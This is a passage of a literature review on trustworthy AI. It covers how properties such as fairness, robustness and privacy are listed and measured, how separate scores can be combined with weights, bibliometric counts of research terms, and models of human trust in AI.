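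Another of their figures was misleading from the start. They say that training and fine-tuning a large Transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT, uses five times as much energy as a car over its lifetime. The table they reproduce gives 192 pounds of carbon dioxide for training one such model. The total that is five times the car's is 626,155 pounds, and it includes emissions from an automated search through many possible designs.

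The stages Li and colleagues describe fit a company that collects its own data, trains its own model and runs the finished product. But they point out that most developers who adapt a large pre-trained model have to do so without auditing how its makers built it. Their examples, BERT and GPT-3, are dated, but the problem remains. Another company has already prepared the data and done much of the algorithm design, so these developers mostly can't use the methods listed for those stages.

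Wu and colleagues list common sense and creativity among the things that are very hard for machines. That claim was already doubtful in 2023, and it describes the language models of 2026 poorly.

Lists of properties remain common. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a research paper on auditing software without revealing its contents, restates Liu and colleagues' six properties. It then concentrates on accountability, following Li and colleagues' view that accountability applies at every stage. It uses both schemes directly, though it is not a review. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) cites both surveys, but the citations alone do not show that it uses either scheme.

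Among recent reviews, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) is closest to Liu and colleagues' survey. Its five branches are robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and accountability, which is their list without environmental well-being. It also sorts the challenges of machine learning by phase of development. Similar lists appear in policy documents, which reviews can draw on directly, so the resemblance doesn't prove borrowing from either survey. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), for example, starts from the European requirements.

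Two surveys of AI agents, which can take actions as well as give answers, change the list more. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) has five dimensions and omits fairness. It treats auditability as the source of evidence for the rest, since nobody can check a claim about safety or robustness without a record of what the agent did. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) has two core dimensions, one covering safety and robustness and the other covering privacy and system security. It treats fairness, transparency and accountability as complementary concerns.

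The work on data, trust marks and language models described above also still divides its material by stage, although that division could have come from software engineering, where it is much older than any of these surveys. None of these works from 2025 and 2026 arranges its material by level of trust.

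## Reviews of how each property is measured

A list of properties gives developers goals, but they need measures to find out how close they are to meeting them. A 2024 systematic review by McCormack and Bendechache groups the available evaluation criteria by the seven European requirements. They found and classified established metrics for fairness, but could offer only starting points for the other six requirements, which researchers have studied less.

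Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reached a similar result by counting. They ran a scoping review of computing papers that propose a way to measure whether an AI system follows an ethical principle. They tested 108 search queries and kept 22, which returned 1,677 papers published between January 2017 and August 2023. They added 310 papers by following citations and 40 that experts recommended. At least two researchers screened each paper. They included 257 papers, which contained 791 measures.

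| Principle | Measures | Share of 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14% |
| Trust | 84 | 11% |
| Seven others together | 79 | 10% |

Robustness is missing because the 11 principles, which come from a 2019 synthesis of AI ethics, do not include it by name. The closest principle is non-maleficence (avoiding harm), one of the seven at the bottom. The search would probably have missed a paper that tests an image classifier against adversarial examples and never mentions ethics. The table therefore can't show that researchers measure fairness better than robustness.

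Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, say that evaluators can rely on established metrics and tests for technical requirements such as robustness, while human-centred requirements, which they say include fairness, often need a more nuanced assessment.

The disagreement is mostly about what "established" means. Fairness metrics are established in the sense that researchers know them well and free software computes them, but researchers don't agree on which to use. Kowald and colleagues cite an overview of the 20 most prominent definitions of fairness and note that many contradict each other, so a model usually can't satisfy them all. A fairness score can also change when a researcher only changes how the data is split into training and test sets.

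### What the measures capture

Most of the 791 measures apply to a model (57%) or its output (43%), and some apply to both. Another 16% apply to the data and 25% to the way people interact with the output, though these groups can overlap with the others. The pattern differs by principle. About 88% of fairness measures assess the model or its output. One example is disparate impact, which divides the rate of favourable outcomes in a disadvantaged group by the rate in an advantaged one. If a bank approves 30% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the advantaged group, the ratio is 0.5.

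Privacy measures mostly concern the data. One is the k-value, the size of the smallest group of matching records after a hospital removes or blurs identifying details. If k is 5, every patient's record matches at least four others. Nearly all trust measures (96%) concern interaction with people, which is expected because trust is an attitude.

Explanations are hard to evaluate because there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. A test set of X-rays includes the correct diagnoses, but not the correct explanations of a model's diagnoses. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* describes three levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. Researchers can test an explanation on its real users, such as radiologists looking for fractures. They can give laypeople a simplified task. Or they can use a proxy that doesn't involve people, such as the depth of a decision tree,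 on the assumption that a shallower tree is easier to follow.

Rismani and colleagues also looked at whether the measures connect to harm. In the chain of concepts they borrow from safety engineering, an attribute, such as the share of loans approved in each group, becomes a hazard when it goes outside a set limit, and the hazard can lead to harm, such as a family being unable to buy a home. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. Many papers also give little guidance on where to set the limit, so a developer who learns that her model has an accuracy gap of 6 points may find no advice on whether that is acceptable.

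### Measuring several properties at once

Only 23 of the 791 measures (2.9%) fall under more than one principle. The pairs include transparency with trust, fairness with privacy, and dignity with fairness. This is weak support for the complaint that researchers study the properties one at a time, because they usually design a measure to capture one thing. A paper that reports a fairness measure and a privacy measure for the same model would add two measures to the count, each under a single principle. A better test would be to count the papers that cover more than one principle. Rismani and colleagues have published their dataset with the source of each measure, so the measures could be regrouped by paper.

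The count can also miss measures of trade-offs. For example, the "price of fairness" is the increase in a model's error that a developer has to accept to reduce a disparity. It measures a conflict between fairness and accuracy, but accuracy is not one of the 11 principles.

Kowald and colleagues' paper counts are a poor guide to how much research exists on each of their six requirements, because they searched for each one separately and began every search with the same number of abstracts. For each requirement, they screened the 100 abstracts that the Scopus database ranked as most relevant, then followed references and searched Google Scholar to fill gaps. They left out papers that applied only to one use or industry. Their 183 papers include 47 on transparency and explainability, 37 on privacy and security, 35 on fairness, 23 on accountability, 21 on robustness and accuracy, and 20 on human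 agency and oversight.

Their contribution is to treat every requirement in the same way, with a definition and methods to establish and evaluate it. This is most useful for human agency and oversight, which Liu and colleagues left to future work. A designer establishes oversight by deciding how closely people will be involved. A doctor who reviews every suggested diagnosis is "in the loop", while an operator who watches a self-driving car remotely and steps in only in emergencies is "on the loop".

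Kowald and colleagues propose evaluating human agency at four levels, starting with the lowest. The first is whether the people involved know enough about AI, which an evaluator can check with a test. The second is whether they can understand the particular system. The third is whether they really oversee it, which requires watching them at work, since a doctor who approves every suggestion within two seconds isn't really overseeing the system. The last is agency itself, people's control over important parts of their lives. Kowald and colleagues consider this the hardest to verify and suggest that a lack of agency may be easier to detect.

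In *Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) derive common dimensions of trustworthiness from existing evaluation frameworks instead of ethical principles. Like Kowald and colleagues, they survey the literature for ways to evaluate each dimension, especially quantitative metrics. They then map the results to the stages of machine learning to produce their own framework. Schreiner and Kemmerzell (2024) had earlier proposed something closer to a joint test in *Towards a Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy AI in Facial Analysis*. They observe that previous research had examined fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability individually, and outline a framework for quantifying the interactions between them.

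### Why separate scores do not add up

Suppose a bank finds that its loan model has an accuracy gap of 8 percentage points and a privacy loss of 3, on a scale with no upper limit where lower is better. Loan officers rate the model's explanations 4 out of 5. Adding these numbers to get 15 would be meaningless because they are measured on different scales.

Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, compare this to combining "oranges and apples". They argue that, strictly speaking, nobody can measure trustworthiness, because measuring means comparing a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind. But evaluators can place each attribute on a scale, and Mattioli and colleagues propose to combine the scales with methods from decision analysis. If x₁ to xₙ are the measurements, the overall score is

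u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)).

Each function uᵢ converts one measurement to a number between 0 (the property is absent) and 1 (the property is fully satisfied). The function F then combines these numbers, usually as a weighted sum.

The conversion already involves a judgement. If the bank gives a gap of 20 points a score of 0, and scores smaller gaps in proportion, its gap of 8 points scores 0.6. If it gives a gap of 10 points a score of 0, the 8-point gap scores 0.2.

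The properties also protect different people. Privacy matters to the past customers whose records trained the model. Fairness matters to loan applicants from groups the model serves badly, and robustness matters to the bank, which would lose money to fraud. In a weighted sum, better fraud protection for the bank can offset worse treatment of minority applicants, even though it does not benefit them. *Letting Go of the Numbers* adds that a full assessment also needs qualitative measures, because it depends partly on how users and affected people perceive the system.

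Someone then has to choose the weights. In this invented example, a bank compares three systems whose scores it has converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Fairness | Robustness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 95 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 75 |

The bank's compliance officer gives fairness 60% of the weight and the other two properties 20% each. The head of security gives robustness 60%. A third manager weights all three equally.

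| System | Equal weights | Fairness 60% | Robustness 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | **78** | 66 |
| B | 70 | 64 | **80** |
| C | **75** | 77 | 73 |

Each system ranks first for one of the three managers. The managers agree on every measurement but disagree about what matters, so further testing would not settle which system is best. Equal weights are no more neutral than the others, since they treat a point of explainability as worth as much as a point of fairness. Standards bodies do not supply the weights either. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026), the relevance of each characteristic in the ISO/IEC vocabulary of trustworthiness depends on the system and its use.

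A weighted sum also assumes that the criteria are independent, which Mattioli and colleagues consider a major limitation. A bank, for example, might value good explanations highly in a fair model and hardly at all in an unfair one. They suggest the Choquet integral, which allows a weight for every combination of properties as well as for each one. This makes the method more complex, since seven properties require 126 weights. The method also describes only how much people value combinations, so it can't be used to predict whether making a model more robust will make it less fair.

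### The case for a combined score

A bank choosing a loan model has to settle on one, however many scores it compares. If it doesn't set weights for the properties, its managers will still weigh them in their heads, where nobody can inspect or challenge the weights. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that consumers, governments and business buyers must be able to rank systems by trustworthiness, because otherwise they can't consistently reward the better ones. Computer security has a precedent in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each software flaw a single score so that administrators can assess the risk quickly (*Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications*, 2024).

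One way to avoid weighting the properties is to discard only the systems that another system beats on every property. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, tried this on published scores for language models and found that it eliminates few candidates. It removed one of eight models in one set and at most 10 of 21 in another.

Steinle proposes drawing thousands of sets of weights at random and scoring each model by how often it comes first. A user who cares more about privacy can make the draw favour higher weights for it, and one who is unsure can allow a wide range of weights. When the draw favoured no property, GPT-4 came first in about 45% of the draws for the 21 models, and only five models ever came first. The method usefully shows how much the choice of model depends on the weights. But a model that is always a close second scores zero, a problem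 Steinle acknowledges. Baidu's ERNIE, for example, had the second-highest average but scored zero.

The choice of weights sometimes hardly matters. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 language models on financial tasks by the average of nine metrics, then repeats the ranking with each metric removed in turn. The order stayed the same in five of the nine cases, and even in the worst case only one pair of models changed places (a Kendall's tau of 0.974, where 1 means an identical order). However, these metrics mostly measure how well a model does its task, so a strong model tends to do well on all of them. Weights may matter more when a score combines fairness and robustness, because a model that does better on one may do worse on the other.

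*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports trust scores for 10 add-ons for AI agents under 100 random sets of weights. For add-ons with strong evidence of every kind, the standard deviation of the scores was at most 10% of the mean. For those with mixed evidence, such as good behaviour but an unclear origin, it was at least 25% of the mean. A combined score is therefore most dependable when the separate scores agree, although a buyer has the least need for a combined score in that case.

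Some evaluators publish only separate scores. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates a system on five dimensions, including transparency and usability, so that users can compare the ratings with what their task requires. Others also publish a combined score. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores for an AI agent into one but keeps all ten in its report. Its default weights have not yet been calibrated against evidence. To limit how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, it caps an agent's total at 30 if the agent scores below 30 out of 100 on security.

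The bank could similarly require a score of at least 60 on every property. It would then reject system B under all three sets of weights, including the one that ranks B first.

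## Counts of terms and citations in AI papers

Bibliometric studies are one way to test the complaint that researchers study the properties one at a time. These studies usually search titles and abstracts for terms such as "fairness" and "robustness" and record which occur in the same paper.

### Thirteen words in 2.3 million papers

The largest count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) merged six databases of scholarly literature and used a classifier, a program that sorts papers by subject, to identify 2,324,124 AI papers published between 2010 and 2021.

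They then searched the titles and abstracts, in English, for 13 terms based on the NIST framework: accountability, bias, explainability, fairness, interpretability, privacy, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and trust. They dropped "valid" and "accurate" because almost any AI paper might use them, for instance to describe predictions of house prices. As a result, a paper on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy counts only as a paper on fairness.

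The search matched 322,209 papers, or 14% of the total. Of these, 88% mention only one of the terms. The other 12%, roughly 39,000 papers, mention more than one. The five commonest pairs are:

| Pair | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | 4,500 |
| Reliability and safety | 4,195 |
| Safety and security | 2,775 |
| Privacy and security | 2,621 |
| Reliability and security | 2,223 |

Neither fairness nor explainability appears in the table. This looks like good evidence that researchers study them on their own, but a ranking by number of papers favours common words. If N is the number of AI papers, and a and b are the numbers that mention each of two words, then the number expected to mention both by chance is

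expected = a × b / N.

Probasco and colleagues do not compare their counts of paired terms with the counts expected by chance, so their table shows which pairs are common but not which properties researchers tend to combine or keep apart. Suppose that out of 2 million papers, 100,000 mention reliability and 80,000 mention robustness. Chance alone would put both words in 4,000 papers. If 5,000 papers mention fairness and 8,000 mention explainability, chance would put both in only 20. Researchers could then combine fairness and explainability in 400 papers, 20 times the number expected, and the pair would still rank far below the top five.

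Some of the paired terms are also near-synonyms. NIST discusses robustness as part of "valid and reliable", so a paper that mentions reliability and robustness may be about a single characteristic. A paper on "explainable and interpretable" models likewise counts as mentioning two terms. Merging near-synonyms would bring the figure below 12%.

Probasco and colleagues caution that two terms may occur together because both are common, because authors confuse them (as with privacy and security), or because one has several meanings.

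Calls for papers from leading AI conferences group these topics quite differently. In 2023, six calls listed fairness and accountability together, and four of those also listed transparency. The International Conference on Machine Learning had a single heading for trustworthy machine learning that covered accountability, fairness, privacy and robustness, among other topics. A shared heading doesn't require a paper to cover more than one of these topics, and may only mean that a paper on fairness and a paper on robustness end up in the same session.

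### Words with more than one meaning

Probasco and colleagues wanted to find out how often AI researchers use terms that don't mean what the researchers think they mean. They read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term they studied, 650 in all.

"Bias" was the hardest term to interpret. Nearly two thirds of the 50 papers used it in a technical sense, either in "inductive bias", the built-in assumptions that let a model generalize from examples, or in "weights and biases", the numbers that a program adjusts during training. The remaining third dealt with racial or gender bias or with ways to reduce bias. (The summary of the same report says that researchers are evenly split between the two senses.) "Bias" is one of the five most frequent terms in the collection, but counting every paper that uses it as research on fairness would inflate the total.

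Other terms often describe the system that AI is applied to, rather than the AI itself. About a third of the "reliability" papers used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine, and one "resilience" paper was about monitoring pigs. Around half of the "safety" papers used AI to make an existing activity safer, such as work on building sites. Roughly half of the "security" papers applied AI to security problems, mostly in computing, and another eight mentioned security only in passing, as in "food security".

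These uses also distort the count of pairs. For example, a paper might use AI to detect whether builders are wearing helmets and report that the detector is reliable. It would count towards "reliability and safety", the second most common pair, even if it never assessed whether the AI system itself was safe.

The 650 papers are not a random sample, and Probasco and colleagues don't claim they represent the rest. Highly cited papers may use words more carefully than others, or they may come from more fashionable fields. The proportions therefore suggest the problem may be large, but they can't be used to correct the totals.

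A year later, *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), by the same researchers, compared the papers with ten government policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms appeared consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Four of these are among the five rarest terms in the research papers. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability and 276 mentioned accountability.

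Governments also use the words in different ways. Australia, Japan, the UK and the US include discrimination in their definitions of fairness. Canada relies on procedural fairness, which includes an impartial decision-maker, a right to be heard and a right to be told the reasons. A loan model could satisfy the Canadian definition and still have a large accuracy gap. Toney-Wails and colleagues consider such differences small enough to overcome. That may be right for governments negotiating common principles, but a search program cannot identify which definition an author meant.

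### Clusters of papers that cite one another

Citations can help separate papers that use the same word in different senses, because a paper on food security and a paper on attacks against neural networks will rarely cite the same work. Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters according to who cites whom. They found 18 clusters in which at least 25% of the papers were among the 322,209 from the keyword search. They checked the titles of the central papers in each cluster and found all of them relevant to trustworthy AI, including some that contained none of the keywords.

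Toney and Probasco labelled six clusters "Adversarial Attacks", four "Deep Learning", one "Explainable AI" and one "Algorithmic Fairness". The labels are misleading, so these counts don't show that attacks get six times as much attention as explanation or fairness. The cluster labelled "Explainable AI" is about explaining reinforcement learning, while the main explainability cluster, which contains the original papers on LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, is labelled "Deep Learning". A cluster on gender bias in language software is labelled "Word Embeddings". Three of the six attack clusters deal with tricking face or iris recognition, for example by holding up a photograph of someone else.

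Sorting the 18 clusters by the key phrases that Toney and Probasco list for each gives a more even picture.

| Topic | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Privacy (images, speech, federated learning, differential privacy) | 4 |
| Attacks on models | 3 |
| Tricking face and iris recognition | 3 |
| Explainability | 2 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Other (testing, uncertainty, watermarking, robot security) | 4 |

The number of clusters is a poor measure of attention because clusters vary greatly in size. *Who cares about trust?*, a post from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs the map, reports that the 18 clusters contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years, and that some had thousands each. The observatory adds that relevant articles almost certainly appear elsewhere on the map.

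Toney and Probasco also counted how many of the map's roughly 166,000 clusters contain at least one AI paper that uses each term.

| Term | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 |
| Safety | 9,120 |
| Robustness | 8,758 |
| Bias | 7,334 |
| Privacy | 2,620 |
| Explainability | 1,802 |
| Fairness | 958 |
| Accountability | 608 |

They conclude that researchers in many fields expect an AI system to be reliable, safe and robust, whereas fairness, explainability and privacy are closer to research topics. On this view, an engineer who builds a crop-monitoring system will call it reliable without belonging to a community that studies reliability, while most people who write about fairness belong to one that studies it. This would fit the complaint that fairness gets little attention outside its own field.

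However, a rare word can't appear in many clusters. If only 2,000 papers mention fairness, it can appear in at most 2,000 clusters. Showing that a term is concentrated requires comparing the number of clusters it appears in with the number of papers that mention it. Toney and Probasco do have other evidence, since fairness is the leading keyword of one of the 18 clusters despite being rare. Robustness doesn't fit the division well, because it appears in 8,758 clusters and is also the leading keyword in three of the 18.

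The clusters also can't show how often researchers combine properties, because the map assigns each paper to only one cluster. A paper that tests whether adversarial training harms fairness might cite 20 papers on attacks and 10 on fairness, and the map would probably group it with the papers on attacks. Robustness and fairness could therefore form separate clusters even if many papers studied both.

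Citations between clusters would be more informative. Toney and Probasco plot these over time and suggest that the clusters may be strongly connected because of their common theme, but they don't compare the number of links with the number expected by chance. They also list the ten papers that the 18 clusters cite most. Five are about attacks, three about explanation and two about federated learning, and none comes from the fairness clusters. The totals include citations from a paper's own cluster, so papers from a large cluster can fill the list even if no other cluster cites them.

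### A network of words, and 17,799 articles on responsible AI

Derzsy, Majumdar and Malik (2021) studied a smaller collection in more detail in *An Interpretable Graph-based Mapping of Trustworthy Machine Learning Research*. They combined 7,107 papers from a series of machine learning proceedings with 221 from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They counted 484 of the 7,328 papers as work on trustworthy machine learning: all those from FAccT and 263 others that contained at least one of 74 chosen terms.

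They then built a network that links two words if they occur in the same abstract, with a stronger link the more abstracts they share. After removing some very common words, they ran a program that divided the network into 25 communities, which are groups of words with more links among themselves than chance would produce. The modularity was 0.33, meaning the share of link strength inside communities was 33 percentage points higher than in a random network where each word had the same total link strength as in the real one.

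Of 41 word stems related to trustworthiness, 26 fell into one community, including those for "fair", "gender", "racial" and "discrimination". Seven others, mostly about privacy, fell into a second. Derzsy and colleagues suggest that privacy stands apart because it is an older field with more developed theory. The seven include "differential", "mechanism" and "preserve", which are terms from differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person. The split shows that papers on privacy and papers on fairness use different words, but this might be true even if the same people wrote both.

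The stems for "interpret" and "transparent" are in the same network community as those for fairness, which goes against the idea that researchers study explainability and fairness separately. However, nearly half of the 484 papers come from FAccT, a conference with both fairness and transparency in its name, and a call for papers that combines two topics will also bring their words closer together in the network. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) also maps FAccT, along with a second ethics conference, but places explanation at a distance from fairness, so the result seems to depend on the method.

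Derzsy and colleagues sort their words into four categories: privacy, interpretability, fairness and general. They have no category for robustness, although they mention it in their introduction as a quality of trustworthy machine learning. Their network therefore can't show how close work on robustness is to work on fairness.

They also tried to find relevant papers that use none of the chosen terms. Their program scored each paper by how close its words were to those terms in the network. The highest-scoring papers were mostly on technical topics such as reinforcement learning and anomaly detection, so closeness in a network of words is evidently a weak guide to what a paper is about. One paper, on statistical rankings, scored well partly because its abstract contained the word "movie".

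Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, also had no search terms for robustness or adversarial attacks. They searched two databases for articles whose titles or keywords contained words such as "fair", "explainable", "safety", "privacy" or "security", and analysed 17,799 articles from January 2015 to October 2023. They would have included a paper on adversarial training only if its title or keywords contained one of their search terms.

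Zhang and colleagues found that most of the articles linked to a responsibility principle were about privacy or security, and few were about explainability, transparency or trustworthiness. In the CSET count, reliability came first and privacy was not among the top five. The two groups searched different databases and classified papers differently. Zhang and colleagues relied on automatic topic tags, several of which cover privacy and security, such as "internet privacy" and "computer security". A ranking of the properties by popularity therefore depends as much on the search and the tags as on the research.

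Zhang and colleagues cross-tabulate principles with techniques, such as fairness with machine learning or accountability with blockchains, but not principles with one another. Their closest evidence on whether principles are studied together comes from 380 articles that use the phrase "responsible AI". The words in these articles form a scattered network without clear communities, unlike the words analysed by Derzsy and colleagues. But authors who use an umbrella phrase are likely to mention several of the topics it covers, just as a general survey mentions many properties without testing a model for any of them.

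### Counts up to 2025 and the split between safety and ethics

The CSET count ends in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and research has grown a great deal since then. *Responsible AI* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 992 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, but the totals don't show how many papers covered more than one property. The next edition, *Responsible AI* (2026), says there are no standardized data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy or explainability. One study of a narrower field, *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), covers publications on language models.

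Several recent researchers have also asked whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers have become separate communities. Safety researchers have mostly worried about robustness and keeping powerful systems under control, while ethics researchers have mostly worried about fairness, accountability and transparency. A split would help explain why few people study robustness and fairness together.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Of these, 44.6% used only safety terms, 45.9% used only ethics terms and 9.5% used both. The 9.5% is close to CSET's 12%, probably by coincidence, since the two studies used different terms and grouped them differently.

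They also examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, and report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%, so the division looks deep.

It is less clear how Roytburg and Miller counted authors whose papers include both safety and ethics terms. By their own classification, these mixed authors make up 51% of the 4,564, yet their percentages imply only two groups. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own side. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The share within one community is then 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, which leaves no collaborations for a third group. The mixed authors must have been either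 left out, in which case the 83.1% describes less than half of the authors, or assigned to one side, in which case it counts many people who have worked on both as specialists.

Roytburg and Miller also compared the network with versions in which the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, and the division looks smaller in this comparison. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. They stress that a few people connect the two sides, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure is 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of that dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network, in which some authors have many more collaborators than others, and very little comes from the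 split between safety and ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the AI ethics and AI safety communities write about. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of FAccT and of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Their 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 organizations and some individual researchers. They classified papers by source, so a FAccT paper on adversarial attacks counts as an ethics paper.

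The words "fairness" and "bias" are typical of ethics papers, and "robustness" and "adversarial" of safety papers. The two groups' titles and abstracts have become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that some of the recent change may come from researchers using AI tools that make everyone's prose sound alike.

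They also read the abstracts and sorted them by the risks discussed, which revealed overlaps that are hard to see in word lists. Both communities worry about systems that people can't interpret. Ethics researchers tend to ask whether a person can act on an explanation, while safety researchers tend to ask whether it helps them monitor and control the model. When the data change after training, safety researchers look for a loss of performance, and ethics researchers often ask whether the model remains fair. A paper on whether a model stays fair under changed conditions deals with both fairness and robustness, even if the word "robustness" never appears in it.

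### From a shared abstract to joint study

A count of words gives the share of papers that mention more than one property, and the complaint is about the share that study more than one. Let p be the share that mention more than one, s the proportion of those that really study more than one, and u the proportion of the remaining papers that study more than one without naming them in the title or abstract. Then

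joint share = p × s + (1 − p) × u.

CSET's figure gives p = 0.12. Nobody has measured s or u, so the values below are invented.

| s | u | Joint share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 23.6% |

Because 88% of the papers mention only one term, a small change in u has a large effect on the number of unnamed joint studies. If s is 50%, they outnumber the named ones once u reaches 7%.

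The proportion s is below 100%. Of the 50 highly cited papers that mention trust, 40 also mention another of the 13 terms, most often privacy, security or explainability. But a paper that presents a new explanation method "to increase trust" may not test trust.

There are also signs that u is above zero. The keyword search found only 30% of the papers in the cluster on algorithmic fairness. It may have missed some of the others because the classifier didn't recognize them as AI papers, but some probably discuss discrimination or equal treatment without using any of the 13 terms. In the main cluster on adversarial attacks, the share of papers with a keyword rose from 25% to 57% over several years. If authors increasingly add such words to their abstracts, pairs of these words will become more common even if nobody changes what they test.

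A low share of papers covering several of these topics together would also be hard to interpret without a baseline. Most papers answer one question, and a researcher who proves a theorem about privacy has no obvious reason to measure fairness. Leaving out the other topics is a more serious problem in papers that offer a method for practical use, such as a way to make loan models fairer, because a bank that adopts the method will also get its side effects.

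Researchers could therefore test this directly by taking papers that propose a method for improving one property and checking whether their experiments report results for another. Sampling papers with and without a second keyword would give estimates of s and u. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to decide which papers belonged in their collection, and checked their keyword search against 225 hand-labelled examples. Researchers could similarly use a model to read the full text of several thousand papers and check a sample of its answers by hand.

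## Reviews of trust in people and trustworthiness in systems

Searching abstracts for the word "trust" doesn't show whether researchers asked people about their trust, watched how they behaved or tested a system, so somebody has to read the papers. One group of reviewers has done this for experiments and surveys on people's trust in AI, and another for conference papers on the trustworthiness of AI systems.

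### 1,156 studies of people's trust

Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, searched five databases for articles from 2000 to 2023. An article had to contain a term for AI (including "robot" and "autonomous vehicle"), a form of the word "trust" and a term for measurement, such as "experiment" or "questionnaire". The search returned 15,144 articles. After screening titles and abstracts, the reviewers read 1,478 in full and kept 1,156. They left out simulations without real participants and studies of trust in the organization behind a system.

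The selection also depends on the words the articles use. A study of how often doctors accepted a program's advice would qualify if the researchers called this measure "trust", but not if they called it "reliance", because Benk and colleagues regard reliance as a separate concept.

Technical fields such as robotics and computer science produced 57.8% of the articles, while psychology and the social sciences produced 17.8%. The choice of databases may have raised the technical share a little, since two of the five belong to the engineering and computing societies IEEE and ACM.

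To see which ideas connect these fields, Benk and colleagues analysed co-citations among the 36,306 works that the articles cite. Two works are co-cited when a later article cites both. For example, if 40 articles cite both a management paper and an engineering paper, their link has a strength of 40, even if neither cites the other. A program then groups works with strong links into clusters.

The analysis by Benk and colleagues found three main clusters of works. Eight of the ten most influential works are in one cluster, and another contains more recent works, including the paper that introduced LIME. A similar analysis of journals and conferences also found three main clusters, which they label human factors and ergonomics (the study of how people operate machines); management, technology and economics; and computer science. When they discuss the results, however, they replace computer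 science with social robotics, although their map places the main social robotics journal in the human factors cluster. This inconsistency suggests that the boundaries between the clusters are a matter of judgement.

Two older models of trust are near the centre of the map and help link the clusters. One describes trust between people at work, and 14.5% of the 1,156 articles cite it. The other describes trust in automation, and 25.9% cite it.

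### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that person. An employee who tells her mentor about a serious mistake trusts him in this sense, because he could use the information against her.

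In their model, the amount of trust depends on four things:

trust = f(perceived ability, perceived benevolence, perceived integrity, propensity to trust).

Ability is skill in the relevant area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is keeping to principles she finds acceptable. Propensity is her general willingness to trust others, which matters most before she knows anything about the mentor. Mayer and colleagues do not specify the form of f, but they argue that a perceived lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust. A capable and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might report her mistake for the good of the company. A kind but incompetent one might mention it to the wrong person.

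They also distinguish trust from behavior that resembles it. An employee who distrusts a colleague may still cooperate with him because she knows a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Similarly, a doctor may follow a program's advice because the hospital requires it, without trusting the program.

Because the model uses perceived ability, kindness and honesty, it predicts how much people will trust someone, not how much they should. People will trust a swindler who seems to have these qualities as much as someone who really has them.

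The model is also hard to apply to some software because Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own. That fits a chatbot better than a loan-scoring system, which people don't expect to be kind. Researchers on trust in AI rarely cited the model before 2012, but by 2021 it was their third most cited work, according to Benk and colleagues. This may be because AI systems had started to seem less like tools and more like colleagues.

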